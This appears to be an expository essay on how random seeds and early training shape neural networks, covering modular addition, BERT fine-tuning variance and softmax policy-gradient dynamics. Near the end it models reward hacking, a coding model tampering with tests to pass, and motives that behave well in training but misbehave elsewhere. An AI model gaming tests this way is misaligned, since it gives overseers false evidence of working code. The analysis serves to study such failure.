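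The initial signal has a correlation of 0.85 with survival rates, but it doesn't determine the outcome of a single run. Runs from the same embedding kept different frequencies, so the other weights and the training sums matter too. Ding and colleagues improved the prediction by adding how fast each signal changed in the first four training steps. A simple classifier using both quantities was 83.8 percent accurate at predicting which frequencies would survive. This figure is less impressive if most of the examples were frequencies that disappeared. When four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that each one will disappear is right 86 percent of the time.

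He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived such a competition mathematically. They studied wide networks with a fixed input for each number, where the competition takes place separately inside each unit. At the start, a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are random mixtures of all the frequencies. Each frequency has a strength α in the incoming weights, a strength β in the outgoing weights, and a mismatch D between the angles of the two waves. While the weights are small, these change according to

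dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

where p is the modulus. Greater strength speeds up growth, and it also reduces the mismatch faster, which speeds up growth further. The next table solves these equations for three frequencies in one unit that start with the same strength κ but different mismatches. It shows β as a multiple of its starting value, with time in units of 1/(pκ).

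| Time | Initial mismatch 0° | Initial mismatch 60° | Initial mismatch 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 21.5 | 6.7 | 1.8 |

Halfway through this period the three frequencies are still close in strength, and by the end one of them dominates. He et al. proved that when all frequencies in a unit start equally strong, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate with high probability. If the initial strengths also differ, a frequency that starts stronger is more likely to dominate.

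The proof assumes very small initial weights, training on every possible sum, and units that square their input instead of using ReLU. In experiments with ReLU units and a modulus of 23, each of the 512 units also ended up with a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 possible frequencies.

From practically every starting point, each unit ends with one frequency and a wide network covers them all. Which frequency a unit ends with depends on its initial weights, and under these assumptions we could calculate it from those weights without following the run. The networks of Ding and colleagues are less predictable because all their units share one embedding, in which some frequencies reinforce one another and others compete. For those networks, we have to follow the run at least part of the way, which is presumably why the first four steps improved the prediction.

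### A change of one millionth

Small changes to the initial weights can lead to a visibly different network. In an appendix to *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) describe training a network on modular addition, then repeating the run after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 to the initial weights. The groups of connected units were mostly in the same places, but the connections from the second layer to the output were quite different. Liu and colleagues suspect that training has "many branching points" at which a tiny difference sends the run into another basin of attraction. Their training method, which is meant to make networks easier to read, also periodically swaps units to shorten connections. This could amplify small differences, so ordinary training may be less sensitive.

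But studies of ordinary training also report high sensitivity. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect fades quickly as training continues. So a checkpoint from after the early phase may determine much about the outcome that the initial weights would not if they were rounded even slightly.

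The theory of He and colleagues suggests that a branching point could occur when two frequencies in a unit start with nearly the same advantage. A tiny change can then reverse their order, and growth turns the small lead into a large one. Such a change would not affect a unit in which one frequency starts well ahead. When selection favoured the common trait, the two-trait populations were similarly sensitive only near 50 percent.

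Whether this makes modular addition "sensitive to initial conditions" depends on what counts as a small change to the start and a significant difference in the result, as *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out in general terms. Noise of one millionth is surely small, but the networks that Liu and colleagues trained from slightly different weights all had a similar tree-like structure. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), every seed reached 100 percent accuracy on modular addition, with final losses within 5 percent of each other. On a physics task, classifying states of a magnet, the final losses differed by more than 50 percent.

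### How many units do the work

Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found in *Grokking Can Be Steered* that every learning rule that led to grokking produced the same method of adding angles, but the number of units that carried it out depended on the rule. A learning rule is the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. The networks had 256 units in the first hidden layer. With a standard rule, the layer worked as if about 154 units were equally involved and the rest were idle. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every unit received a learning signal of the same size, the number rose to 254.

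The number of units in use varied little between seeds, so it has an equilibrium explanation. A unit stays in use if its learning signal is large compared with the weight decay or other force that shrinks its weights. The standard rule gives some units too small a signal, and they fall out of use. When Sager and colleagues applied their modified rule to a network that had already learned the task, the computation spread over more units and accuracy stayed the same, so the earlier training with the standard rule had not permanently fixed the smaller number.

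Networks that spread the work more evenly across units lose less accuracy when random units are deleted. Networks that concentrate it have idle units that can be removed to make the network smaller. If these units are kept, the networks learn subtraction about twice as fast after addition, mostly by using them. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton report a related result from three tasks, including modular addition. Networks that grokked and networks that learned steadily ended up with the same features, but their encoding efficiency differed by up to a factor of ten.

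### Does everything converge if the description is abstract enough?

McCracken and colleagues resolved the dispute over Clock and Pizza by describing both more abstractly. An obvious objection is that a sufficiently abstract description can make any successful networks count as converging. They all converge on "a method that adds numbers modulo 59", because we selected them for doing that. Under a sufficiently detailed description, none converge, because no two runs end with exactly the same weights. If we are free to choose the description, the claim that networks converge seems to have very little content.

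McCracken and colleagues recount an earlier proposal that one algorithm covers both modular addition and permutations, the reorderings of a list. Later researchers found that networks trained on permutations used cosets instead. Approximate cosets were then defined broadly enough to include both these cosets and the circles of modular addition. This history gives reason to worry that a description broadened to include each counterexample may eventually exclude nothing.

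The claim about approximate cosets rules out almost every set of numbers to which a single unit might respond. With a modulus of 59 there are 2⁵⁹, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, such sets. At most about 100,000 of them are approximate cosets, because there are 29 circles, 59 places on each to begin a run of neighbours, and 58 possible lengths for the run.

For the later layers, McCracken and colleagues claim only that units respond to combinations of approximate cosets, and the objection is stronger here. A sum of waves at all 29 frequencies can reproduce any list of 59 values, so a good fit using all of them would not be evidence for the claim. A fit with five frequencies has only 11 adjustable numbers and could not match most lists. The claim therefore depends on the finding that a few frequencies are enough.

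An abstract description of a network is empty unless it rules out some networks that would have done the task equally well and predicts the result of some test that was not used to formulate it. The description "adding angles" rules out a network that stores the 3,481 answers in a table. It also predicts what happens when researchers alter a network. For example, He and colleagues took a network trained with ReLU units and replaced the ReLU with other functions, without further training. If the method works as they describe, only the part of the function that has the same value for an input and its negative should matter. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the square or the absolute value of the input, but fell to about 4 percent, the level of guessing, with the input itself or its cube, which lack that part.

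Strevens's procedure also limits how abstract the description can be, since it must still imply the outcome we want to explain. "Adds angles on several circles" is detailed enough to explain why a network gets unseen sums right. It is too abstract to explain how many units we can delete before a network fails, since the networks of Sager and colleagues all add angles but differ in that number. To explain that difference, we have to include the learning rule. To explain why removing the circle of frequency 17 damages one network but not another, we have to include the frequencies, which means including the initial weights again.

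Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case for abstraction, because researchers can test a network on every possible input. Two networks that get all 3,481 sums right behave identically, whatever frequencies they use. There was no such guarantee for the two-weight network on untrained inputs. For most tasks nobody can list all the inputs, so networks that use the same abstract method and have scored the same on every test so far may still differ on inputs unlike their training data.

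## Models retrained with different random seeds

Two language models can score almost the same on a standard test and still give different answers to unusual sentences. The best-known demonstration used BERT, an early Google language model. BERT came already trained on a large body of text, and users then trained it further on their own tasks, a step called fine-tuning. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 separate times on the same task.

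### One hundred versions of BERT

The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On the standard test, whose examples came from the same source as the training data, all 100 models were between 83.6 and 84.8 percent accurate.

A second test, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to judge that the first sentence implies the second whenever all the words in the second occur in the first. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The models' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 to 66 percent. The table compares this with their accuracy on the standard test and on four other kinds of pair where the same shortcut fails.

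| Test | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 84% | 84% | 85% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into an answer and in the order of the training examples. BERT's own weights, which are the vast majority of the total, were the same at the start of every run.

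The models sometimes behave alike even on unusual inputs. Nearly all of them failed on nearly all the passive sentences, inferring from "The senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers.

The models also shared most of their mistakes on the standard test. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of examples. Each was wrong on about 16 percent, so at least three quarters of one model's errors must also have been the other's. By contrast, Mutlu's paired digit classifiers, which had learned their tasks in reversed order, made almost entirely different mistakes. McCoy and colleagues point out that some examples that every model got wrong have questionable labels. The models may also agree because they all began as the same pretrained BERT.

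Because all 100 models started from the same pretrained weights, their agreement supports only a local equilibrium explanation, in which fine-tuning leads to about 84 percent accuracy from starting points that contain those weights. The experiment did not test whether other pretrained weights would lead to the same result. Similarly, the two-weight networks agreed because they all started near zero. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the models would vary even more if the pretraining were repeated for each one.

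### Trapped or merely slow?

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for a pattern in the differences among these 100 models. They compared the models by drawing a straight line between the weights θ_A and θ_B of two of them and measuring the loss along it, at points

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

If the loss rises in the middle, there is a barrier between the two models. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and should output 1 when the input is 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the output is 0. There is no barrier between the networks at (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5) from the earlier example, because the weights at their midpoint also add up to 2.

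Barriers don't reliably indicate differences in behaviour. The two networks with a barrier between them give the same output for every input, while the outputs of the two without one differ by 3 on the input (1, −1). Juneja and colleagues therefore had to check separately whether barriers were associated with differences in behaviour.

Grouping the 100 BERT models by the barriers between them produced two clusters. The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6 percent on the HANS pairs that defeat the word-overlap shortcut, compared with 30.1 percent for the larger cluster. On the standard test, the smaller cluster averaged 83.9 percent and the larger 84.4 percent. The smaller cluster behaved largely as if word order did not matter. The larger one was more sensitive to grammar, but this led to a different mistake, accepting any complete clause of the first sentence as true. Such a model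 infers from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

When training stopped, the models in the smaller cluster might have been stuck there or still moving toward the larger one. If they were still moving, the seed would affect only how long training takes. Juneja and colleagues examined this with checkpoints from another task, in which BERT judges whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. As training continued, some models near the edge of the smaller cluster moved toward the larger one, while models near the centre of either cluster moved further in. So some runs were slow and others were trapped, at least for the three passes through the data that training lasted.

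This evidence would be stronger if it came from the original task. On the Quora task the two clusters differed little on the diagnostic test, with average scores of 0.436 and 0.424, so the runs shown to be trapped are not the ones with the large difference in behaviour. A trapped run may also still have a path to the other cluster that avoids high loss. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between models from the two clusters of the original task along which the loss on ordinary examples stays nearly constant, but gradient descent did not follow them.

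The clusters also depend on how fine-tuning begins. They became much less distinct when the researchers trained only the classifier on top of BERT first, and then the whole network. The loss has a single valley when only the classifier is trained, so runs with different seeds should finish the first stage, and start the second, with nearly identical weights. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters even with ordinary fine-tuning.

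### Saphra's case for studying training

Naomi Saphra, who worked on the cluster study, drew a general lesson from it in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay for the magazine The Gradient. She criticizes researchers who examine only the finished network and then tell a plausible story about why it has some feature. She compares this to the old European belief that a bird felt honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest. Only the evolutionary history of cuckoos reveals that the bird has been tricked.

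A feature of a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may also be a side effect of training, or a remnant of something that a later feature needed to develop. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis of a finished network on several of its checkpoints, which takes little extra work when they are available.

Saphra restated the argument in a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Some image classifiers contain units that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these units from forming during training, although a researcher who found them might assume that the classifier needs them. She also describes a language model in which an internal structure appeared just before the model rapidly improved at difficult grammar. That timing is better evidence that the two are connected than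 finding both in the finished model.

Saphra concedes that "not all claims require any observation of the training process". Someone who studies only the finished network can establish that a unit responds to a certain property, or that some information is still present. She also says that observing training is not enough to support causal claims, which require interventions.

Her slogan, adapted from the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, is that nothing in AI makes sense "except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", meaning gradient descent on random batches of data. The slogan supports equilibrium explanations as much as causal-sequence ones. Fisher's account of the sex ratio is evolutionary, but it doesn't describe what happened in any particular lineage. Likewise, the argument that weight decay favours circles in modular addition depends on how training works, not on the history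 of one run. The same is true of the selective units in image classifiers, where the evidence came from comparing networks trained in different ways. The cluster study, however, needed checkpoints from individual runs, because researchers could not tell a trapped run from a slow one using only the final models.

### When an outcome is settled

Checkpoints can also show when the outcome of a run became fixed. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random image order and different random alterations, such as crops. They measured the error along the straight line between the two copies' final weights. If it rose by less than 2 percentage points, they counted the outcome as fixed by the time of copying. They repeated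 this from later and later checkpoints to find when each network's outcome became fixed.

| Network | Images | Outcome settled after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% of training |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same trend. To check this, the researchers trained copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for a full-length run, regardless of when the copies were made. The results were indistinguishable from before, so the outcome depends on the state of the network when it is copied, not on the training time remaining. *Model Merging* (2026), which covers ways of combining trained networks, repeats this finding for standard image models.

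The method resembles Lenski's replays of the citrate population from frozen samples. In both, researchers restart a process from successive points and look for the point after which the outcome varies less or not at all.

Kwok and colleagues made the method more precise by giving both copies the same data in the same order and changing one copy slightly. Changing a single weight at the start of training created a barrier between the final networks. The same change had much less effect after 0.5 percent of training. Reordering the hidden units to match the two networks as closely as possible did not lower the barriers, so the copies had probably not just learned the same function with its parts in a different order.

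Weight decay erased the influence of the starting point in the two-weight network, but it made these image classifiers more sensitive to small early changes. This can happen in a landscape with many valleys, because decay can shrink the difference between two runs in the same valley but can't move a run into a different valley. Longer pretraining usually makes fine-tuning less sensitive, but for BERT models on two language tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the most sensitive. The researchers suspect that these models had become too specialized to their pretraining data.

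A date obtained this way applies only to the property and kind of disturbance tested. Frankle and colleagues identified when training settles into one of the regions separated by barriers, but networks in the same region can still differ on unusual inputs, as the two-weight networks do. Researchers would have to branch a BERT run at successive checkpoints and test the branches on the swapped sentences to find out when its answers to them become fixed. A large enough disturbance can also divert a run that ordinary changes in data order no longer affect.

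### Why the seed is not an explanation

Suppose one of the 100 BERT models, trained with seed 37, gets none of the swapped sentences right. Saying "it failed because the seed was 37" explains almost nothing, even though another run with that seed will produce the same model if the software and hardware behave identically. The seed also passes Woodward's test, because some other seed would have led to a different result.

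Seed 37 determines a long list of random choices, nearly all of them irrelevant to the swapped sentences. Knowing the seed doesn't help with other cases either, because seed 38 produces choices no more similar to those of seed 37 than any other seed does. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that even the same seed gives unrelated initial weights to networks of different sizes.

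To give a causal-sequence explanation, a developer has to find which of these choices made the difference. The developer could start by changing only the classifier's initial weights, and then only the order of the examples, to see which reverses the result. If the order matters, the developer can narrow down when it matters by copying the model partway through training and continuing each copy with a different order. If copies made at step 500 end up with different answers to the swapped sentences, but copies made at step 1,000 agree, the outcome was settled between those steps. The developer can then exchange the examples from that interval between a run that succeeds and one that fails. If the outcomes also switch, the developer can cite those examples in the explanation.

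This search may not single out one event, because many small changes near the start of training can send a run to a different basin, and each passes Woodward's test. The most useful explanation may then be that the run passed close to a border between basins, along with a description of where that border lies.

### Language models trained from scratch

The BERT experiments did not show what happens when pretraining itself is repeated. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run started from its own initial weights and trained on the same text in a different order.

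The runs were mostly alike. Accuracy on a range of tests rose at about the same stage of training regardless of the seed, and so did the amount of grammatical information in the models' internal activity. This is much better evidence for a wide basin than the agreement among fine-tuned copies of BERT, although all these models are small by current standards.

Individual answers agreed less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

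κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If each question has four options that the models choose equally often, chance agreement is 25 percent, and a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62 percent of the questions. κ was higher, at about 0.7, around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models could do very little. The researchers suspect that all the models first settled on the same wrong default answers. High agreement between seeds therefore does not always mean that training has found a good solution.

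Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size (seeds 3 and 4), had sudden jumps in the loss and poor final scores. To see when these runs departed from the others, the researchers calculated summary statistics at each checkpoint, such as the weights' overall size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that sorted the checkpoints into a small number of states. Healthy runs passed through the states in a fixed order. The two bad runs entered one state too early, skipped the next, and later fell back to earlier states. These deviations began long before the runs' scores dropped.

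This is part of a causal sequence, but it doesn't identify the event that set the two runs on their course. It also didn't give a usable warning, since the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final scores from an incomplete run. They suggest that connecting such states with the development of particular mechanisms may require experiments that intervene in training.

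Runs can also take different paths to the same result. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this use of hidden Markov models and applied it to 40 seeds on each of several tasks. On modular addition, the runs took several routes to low loss, and the longest route took thousands more passes through the data than the shortest. An equilibrium explanation can explain the low final loss in these runs, but the time each run took to reach it depends on the route.

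Image classifiers all followed a single route, but some runs took detours when the researchers removed two standard components that make such networks easier to train. The single route was therefore not due to the task. On the grokking tasks, adding normalization layers and making similar changes made runs less sensitive to the seed. Developers can therefore partly control how sensitive training is to its history.

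### Outcomes that split into two groups

Researchers who use only a few seeds can easily miss that a result clusters around two values, with little in between. Zhao and colleagues trained between 80 and 250 networks in each setting and found this pattern in several tasks.

One task was to turn English statements into questions. "The bird that can sing does fly" becomes "Does the bird that can sing fly?", because English moves the main auxiliary verb. A network could also learn to move whichever auxiliary comes first, which would give "Can the bird that sing does fly?" The training questions fit both rules. Zhao and colleagues tested the networks on sentences for which the two rules give different questions. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100 percent, which means they had learned the English rule, while some scored 0. Three-layer networks scored around 70 percent and seldom followed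 either rule consistently.

Another experiment started with Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. The researchers replaced part of its last layers with random weights and trained it further on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because the models had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10 percent, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around or above that level.

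Whether a model learns the answer format therefore has an equilibrium explanation when the training mixture contains either plenty of questions or very few. In between, an explanation of what a particular run learned has to include something that its seed determined, but the share of runs that learn the format can be explained without this, since it rises with the number of questions in the mixture. These runs also started from the same pretrained model, so the mixtures at which different seeds lead to different outcomes may not be the same for another model.

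The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the multiple-choice questions, which varies continuously, so it was not just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. The distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds, however, had a single smooth peak, so a developer who watched only the training loss would have had no reason to suspect two kinds of model.

Researchers can use this variation to find which internal features accompany which behaviours. *Quanta Magazine* quotes Saphra's view that a link between structure and behaviour across many seeds supports stronger claims than one finished model does. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that, across a population of models, certain attention patterns predicted which models would follow a hierarchical rule on unfamiliar inputs. Yet interventions suggested that these patterns worked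 against the rule. A feature can be a good predictor because it develops alongside the real cause, so a correlation across seeds can't by itself show that the feature is a step in the causal sequence.

Models can even make the same predictions by relying on different input features. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) retrained small networks many times and calculated how much each feature contributed to their predictions. Networks that diagnosed breast cancer relied on the features in roughly the same way every time, but those that predicted whether a person had a high income fell into distinct groups that relied on different features with nearly identical accuracy.

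Bensmail calls these groups different mechanisms, but a list of influential features is a much coarser description than the circles and frequencies of modular addition. Two networks could give the same weight to each feature and still combine them differently. The study also covers logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. There the groups came from differences in the strength of a setting similar to weight decay. Each strength has its own equilibrium, so the setting, rather than the starting point, explains why those models differ.

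### Similar losses without a common optimum

Neural networks trained with different seeds usually reach similar losses. They may all have arrived at the best solution, or close to it. *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, a forum post from 2024, offers another explanation. A network might learn many separate parts, each with a certain probability, and the loss might depend on how many it has learned. Different runs would then learn similar numbers of parts, just as two people who each toss a thousand coins get similar numbers of heads.

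Suppose there are 1,000 parts, a run has a 70 percent chance of learning each one, and each part learned lowers the loss by 0.001 from an initial value of 2. The average final loss is 1.300, with a standard deviation of only 0.014. Every run is far from the best possible loss of 1.000. Two typical runs differ in about 420 parts, because each part has a 42 percent chance of being learned by one run and not the other.

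Averaging still explains why the seed makes little difference to the loss. The explanation doesn't follow any run, so it belongs to Sterelny's wider class of robust-process explanations. But it doesn't involve a shared end state that training pushes every run toward, like the one weight decay produces in the two-weight network. So we can't infer from similar losses whether the networks have learned the same things.

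The post cites the lottery ticket experiments as evidence that ordinary training misses the best solution. In these experiments, researchers train a network, remove most of its connections, and retrain the smaller network. It does well if they reset its weights to their original starting values, but much worse if they use new random ones. A random start can therefore leave the small network with a worse loss than it is able to reach. The post makes an exception for the training loss of very large networks, which can fit their training data almost perfectly.

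The post also argues that a solution's basin of attraction depends on whether training can build the solution in small, individually useful steps. Two craters may look identical at the bottom, but if a long valley leads down into only one of them, far more starting points will end there. On this view, even an equilibrium explanation requires knowing which paths exist, though not which one a run took.

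The most thorough data on seeds come from Jordan (2023), *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42 percent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage on the first half was mostly luck.

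Instead, each image behaved like a separate biased coin. If a share εᵢ of all runs gets image i wrong, and the errors on different images are independent, then the variance of accuracy on n images is

(1/n²) × the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all images

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the observed value was 0.149. Among the networks, 36.2 percent classified one image correctly and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97 percent of networks would get both right, and 21.83 percent did.

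These results fit the averaging explanation, but they concern test images, not internal parts, so they don't show that the networks are far from an optimum. After only four passes, however, the standard deviation was 0.56 points instead of the 0.22 that independent errors would produce. Runs that did well on one half of the images also tended to do well on the other, so some of those classifiers really were better. Longer training removed most of that difference, as we would expect if training pushes runs toward a common level of accuracy.

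Jordan found two exceptions to the pattern: unstable fine-tuning of a larger version of BERT and tests on data unlike the training data. The swapped sentences are an example of the second. If the 100 BERT models' errors had been independent from sentence to sentence, the standard deviation could not have been more than about 4 percentage points, even with only 100 such sentences, but it was 17. Individual models must have tended to get many of these sentences right or wrong together, as they would if the answers depended on a strategy shared across sentences.

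The averaging explanation is also consistent with this. A total over many parts varies little between seeds, but a behaviour that depends on one part is present in some runs and absent in others. Training losses across seeds would then form a single peak and multiple-choice results would form two groups, as Zhao and colleagues observed.

In a reply to the post, Simon-Pepin Lehalleur summarized its position as a lot of path dependence in the weights but very little in the function a network computes. Jordan's results support this for images like those in training, but it is false for the swapped sentences, where the 100 models computed noticeably different functions.

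## Reinforcement learning when two strategies earn equal or unequal reward

In the training runs described so far, the data specified the desired output for each input. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a grader, usually a program or another model, gives each one a score, called the reward. Training makes responses with above-average reward more probable. Developers train language models this way after pretraining, especially on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. Reinforcement learning then starts from the pretrained model, whose most important property is how often it already gives each kind of response.

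A model's policy gives the probability of each response it might produce to an input. There are too many possible responses to track individually, so theorists often group them into a few strategies and study how each strategy's probability changes.

### How a strategy becomes more probable

Give each strategy i a score sᵢ, and turn the scores into probabilities with softmax:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all strategies)

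If strategy i earns reward rᵢ, the average reward r̄ is the sum of pᵢrᵢ over all strategies. Training moves each score in proportion to its effect on r̄. A small increase in sᵢ raises pᵢ by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) times that increase and lowers every other pⱼ by pᵢpⱼ times it. Adding up the rewards gained and lost gives

dsᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the softmax policy gradient. The term in brackets is the strategy's advantage, how much more reward it earns than the average. The factor pᵢ appears because training samples a strategy's reward only when the model uses that strategy.

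### Two strategies with the same reward

Suppose a model solves a task by one method with probability 0.3 and by another with probability 0.1, and fails with probability 0.6. Both methods earn a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. The scores change at these rates:

- more common method: 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18
- less common method: 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06
- failure: 0.6 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.24

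The two methods are equally good, but the more common one gains three times as fast. Following the equation further gives these probabilities:

| Training time t | More common method | Less common method | Failure | Ratio of the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% | 3 |
| 10 | 82.2% | 9.4% | 8.3% | 9 |
| 100 | 96.4% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 32 |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 103 |

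Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result, published a short proof in 2026 that the ratio always rises. The ratio p₁/p₂ equals e^(s₁ − s₂), so it rises whenever s₁ − s₂ does. Both methods have the same advantage, so this difference changes at the rate

(p₁ − p₂)(r* − r̄)

where r* is the reward they share, the highest available. The second bracket is positive as long as the model sometimes fails, and the first is positive as long as the first method is ahead. To lose its lead, the first method would have to see s₁ − s₂ shrink, but the difference grows for as long as the lead lasts. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, had already proved this by another route. They also showed that every strategy with less than the highest reward shrinks toward zero.

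In this example, the ratio keeps rising and never levels off. Throughout training, e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂) stays constant, much as w₁ − w₂ did in the two-weight network. The less common method's score therefore stays below a fixed bound, while the other score grows without limit.

The model ends up succeeding from any start in which success is possible, so its success has a global equilibrium explanation. The method it ends up using depends on which one was ahead at the start, so the explanation for the method is local. An equal split between the methods is an unstable equilibrium, like the 50 percent point in the two-trait population when selection favoured the common trait. But the common trait was fitter in that population, whereas here the methods are equally good. Two equally fit traits in a population would keep their ratio, apart from chance.

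### When cheating pays more

Now suppose a model can do 80 percent of a set of coding tasks properly, while a hack, such as tampering with the tests, always passes. Geodesic represents this case with average rewards of 0.8 for faithful work, 1 for hacking and 0 for failure. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.35 for faithful work, 0.05 for hacking and 0.60 for failure, the average reward is 0.33. The score for faithful work then rises at a rate of 0.35 × (0.8 − 0.33) ≈ 0.165, and the score for hacking at 0.05 × (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.034.

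| Training time t | Hack | Faithful work | Failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 85.3% | 10.2% | 0.73 |
| 60 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 1.4% | 0.79 |
| 120 | 4.1% | 95.1% | 0.8% | 0.80 |
| 200 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.85 |
| 300 | 97% | 3% | under 1% | 0.99 |

While failures are common, both successful strategies earn well above the average reward, and faithful work gains faster because the model uses it seven times as often as the hack. Once failures are rare, the average reward is close to 0.8, so faithful work has almost no advantage, while the hack still has an advantage of 0.2. The hack overtakes faithful work at about t = 209, long after the average reward seemed to have settled.

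In this model, hacking eventually takes over from any start in which it has some probability, so the takeover is a global equilibrium. But a developer who stops training at t = 100 gets a model that works faithfully about 96 percent of the time, and we can explain that only if we know that hacking was rare at the start. Similarly, the output of the two-weight network with weight decay for (1, −1) depended on the starting point until decay had had time to act. When hacking is rare at the start, halving its initial probability makes the takeover take roughly four times as long.

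### What random sampling adds

The equation assumes that the average result of every strategy is known. In practice, training estimates these averages from a sampled group of responses. In the method that Geodesic simulated, a strategy's score changes in proportion to its share of the group times the difference between its reward and the group's average reward.

Suppose two successful methods each have a probability of 0.2, and a group of eight responses contains, by chance, three from the first method, one from the second and four failures. The group's average reward is 0.5, so the score changes are proportional to 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.19 for the first method and 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.06 for the second. The first method is now more probable than the second, so the next group will probably contain more of it.

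In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with two methods exactly tied ended far apart, especially with small groups and large steps. With larger groups and smaller steps, the runs stayed closer to the path that the equation predicts. A few sampled runs also learned to hack because the hack came up early, even though they began at starting points from which the equation predicts faithful work after the same number of steps.

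Sampling can also keep a model from learning a hack. If the model starts out hacking in 5 percent of responses, a group of eight responses contains no hack about two thirds of the time. If it starts at one in a million, about 90 percent of runs would sample 100,000 responses without finding the hack, assuming its probability stays the same. In that case, the hack's eventual win under the equation has little bearing on what a run of practical length will produce.

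Training runs of a real language model can also diverge widely. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the small chat model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times, mostly on questions about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. The request for a reward had two wordings, each used in 30 runs. After training, some models claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another praised its own answer as a "full Band 10/10".

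This is weaker evidence for the tie model than it may seem, because the reward came from the model and could change as the model changed, whereas the equation holds rewards fixed. Zhong also calls the work a toy project. Still, the work shows that explaining the result sometimes requires knowing which responses the run sampled, as well as the starting model and the prompts.

### Strategies that differ only outside training

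The tie matters most when the two strategies behave differently outside training. Geodesic applies the equation to a model's motives. A grader scores only the outputs, so a motive's reward is the average reward of the responses it leads to. Two motives that lead to equally good work in training are therefore tied, even if one would lead the model to misbehave on unfamiliar tasks.

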